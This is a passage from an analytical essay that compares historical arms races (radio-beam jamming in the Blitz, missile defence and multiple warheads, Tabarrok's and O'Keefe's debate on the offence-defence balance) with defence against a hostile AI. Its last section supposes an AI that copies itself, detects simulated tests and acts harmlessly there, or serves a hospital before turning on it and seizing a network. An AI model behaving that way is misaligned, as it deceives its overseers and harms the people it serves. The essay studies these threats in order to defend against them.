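| Y-Gerät | One beam, plus a radio signal that measured the plane's distance | Winter of 1940–41 | False distance signals from an idle BBC television transmitter, from February 1941 |

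Britain was not yet jamming X-Gerät effectively on the night of 14 November, when a specialist German unit used it to mark Coventry with fires for hundreds of other bombers. The raid killed more than 500 people. According to Jones, the British jammers were sending a tone of 1,500 cycles a second, but the German receivers filtered out everything except 2,000. A bomber carrying one of these receivers had come down on the south coast eight days earlier, but nobody had measured its filter in time. Correct jamming might not have saved Coventry, because the moon was bright and the city was easy to see.

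Each German improvement gave the attackers at most a few months of better bombing, and Y-Gerät only weeks, because Jones's team had learned what to look for. The contest ended in 1941, when Germany moved most of its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union.

The defenders' technology was often cruder than the attackers'. Guiding a bomber to a city 300 miles away takes precise equipment, but jamming its guidance signal takes much simpler equipment. A less capable defensive AI could similarly beat a more capable hostile one if it could attack something the hostile AI depended on, such as its communications. The timing premise mattered more than the contest premise, because people had already died before the jammers worked.

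### Missile defence

Stopping an attack is sometimes harder than launching it. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing interceptors to shoot down nuclear missiles. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, argued in 1967 that a large American defence would only provoke the Soviets into adding enough weapons to offset it. His concern resembles the fear terms in Richardson's equations.

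Multiple warheads made the defender's problem worse. Suppose a missile costs $M$ and carries $w$ warheads that separate in flight, and the defender fires $n$ interceptors at each warhead, at a cost of $c$ each. For every dollar the attacker spends, the defender has to spend

$$R = \frac{wnc}{M}.$$

In an invented example, an interceptor costs a quarter as much as a missile, and the defender fires two interceptors at each warhead. $R$ is 0.5 when the missile carries one warhead, so the defence is cheaper, but $R$ rises to 1.5 with three warheads and 5 with ten. Extra warheads aren't free, but they cost much less than extra missiles. The attacker could also add light decoys, which in space follow the same path as real warheads.

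The United States began deploying a missile with three warheads in 1970, partly to get past the defences the Soviets were building around Moscow. In 1972, the two countries signed a treaty that limited each to 200 interceptors across two sites, and in 1974 they cut this to 100 at one site. The only American site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in 1975 and closed within months.

Missile defense, the newer system, never had a period of advantage over the missiles, so the premise of the contest failed. This was never tested in a war, and the conclusion assumes the goal was to protect whole cities from a nuclear power, where even a few missiles getting through would be catastrophic. The same interceptors might have been worth their price against a country with five missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also held for three decades because each government could watch the other's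 sites by satellite and both wanted to survive. A hostile AI might have no reason to sign such a treaty or keep to it.

### Tabarrok's argument that the balance rarely changes

Advantages in these cases were mostly temporary. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, thinks this is normal. He argues that the offence-defence balance has stayed very stable through several technological revolutions, so the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to upset it.

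He has three main kinds of evidence:

- **Cybersecurity.** Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. People then might have expected this to let criminals wreck everything, but cyberattacks have neither taken over the world nor disappeared. US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in line with the growth of the economy and of the share of it that is online.
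- **War.** The share of the world's population that dies in wars each year varied enormously between 1400 and 2013, but shows almost no long-run trend, although soldiers went from swords to airstrikes.
- **Biology.** The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, with no noticeable change in the frequency or damage of biological attacks.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders, since an invader has to hold the land it takes and a hacker has to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacks easier therefore threatens everyone, and the balance of power may hardly change. He still expects AI to change the world a great deal, but more as the industrial revolution did than by letting small terrorist groups destroy countries.

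Readers objected that he had left out the standard counterexamples. Cannons made castles much less useful, and machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders an advantage in the First World War that tanks later reduced. Others pointed out that a lone killer can now shoot far more people in a minute than he could have in 1700, even if the balance between states hasn't changed.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, wrote the fullest reply. He agrees that people rely too much on vague intuitions about the balance, but gives four reasons why the data on war don't reassure him.

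He says deaths don't measure the balance between attack and defence, because that balance describes a particular pair of opponents. An era that favours defenders can also be very deadly if it makes wars drag on, as in the First World War. Changes in territory might be a better guide. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1%.

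He also argues that a temporary advantage may be enough. Many states in history conquered or wiped out their neighbours, and it didn't help the victims that the conquerors' weapons later became obsolete. Long-run data can easily hide such a period. If a new weapon doubled the death rate for six months out of every 25 years, the average rate would rise by only about 2%, which is too little to see in a graph as noisy as Tabarrok's.

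O'Keefe next challenges a central part of Tabarrok's explanation. An AI attacker might not also be a defender, because it might not need protection from its own weapons. If it poisoned the atmosphere, people would have to live in sealed buildings or die, but an AI that no longer needed human workers could carry on.

Finally, O'Keefe thought the worst wars were becoming deadlier. By his reading of the data, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people, but several have done so in each century since. A commenter replied that a few extreme wars can easily look like a trend when there isn't one. O'Keefe later said the comment had moved him significantly away from this argument.

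Tabarrok's point about temporary advantages matters most here because it corresponds to the timing premise. He may well be right that defenders catch up in the end, but Britain caught up with X-Gerät only after the bombing of Coventry. His evidence from biology is weaker than it looks, since cheap sequencing lets people read a genome but doesn't by itself help them grow or spread a pathogen. Still, he has a good reply to the claim that a large jump in capability must produce a large jump in harm. Computing has made many such jumps in capability over the last fifty years, and societies adapted to them.

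### Where the comparisons break down

None of these contests involved an AI that could pursue its own goals, and four differences could change the outcome.

**The attacker can copy itself.** Germany had to build every bomber and train every crew, while an AI with access to suitable computers could double its numbers in the time it takes to copy a file. However, a hostile AI would be harder to spread than a worm. Blaster was about six kilobytes long and could run on almost any Windows computer of the time, but the weights of a leading open model take up hundreds of gigabytes and need expensive hardware. Defenders could search the few places that have such hardware far more thoroughly than they could search every home computer. Unlike Blaster, though, the AI's copies could change their methods when defenders found them.

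**Both sides may run nearly identical models.** The British needed a crashed bomber to learn which tone to jam, but defenders who have the same open-weight model as their attackers can run it as often as they like to study its behavior, much as antivirus scanners let a virus decrypt itself in a simulated computer. This probably helps defenders who can patch quickly. However, attackers can also test their methods against the defenders' model until one works, and a frontier model might detect that it is in a simulation and act harmlessly, which viruses in 1995 generally couldn't do.

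**A defender can become the attacker, which helps the hostile side.** The closest precedent comes from 2004, when Sven Jaschan, a German teenager, wrote the Netsky worms. Some versions deleted two rival worms, Bagle and Mydoom, from the computers they infected. New versions kept appearing, and by June there were about 29 of Netsky and 28 of Bagle. A computer that Netsky had rid of Bagle still had a worm, and Jaschan also wrote the Sasser worm. But Netsky was never on the victims' side, and jammers and interceptors have no aims. An AI might defend a hospital faithfully for a year and then turn on it, or remove System A from a network to take the network for itself. Earlier arms races offer little guidance on how to guard against that.

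**AI generations last months.** Britain had almost three years before Germany had a comparable battleship, and antivirus companies had at least that long between major changes in the viruses they faced. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days. Fast replacement helps defenders against a hostile AI that is no longer updated, especially if a large company upgrades their defences for them. But it helps attackers against organisations that act as slowly as the NHS did in 2017. The hospitals whose computers WannaCry locked had left a patch uninstalled for 59 days, which is most of a model's lifetime at OpenAI's recent pace.
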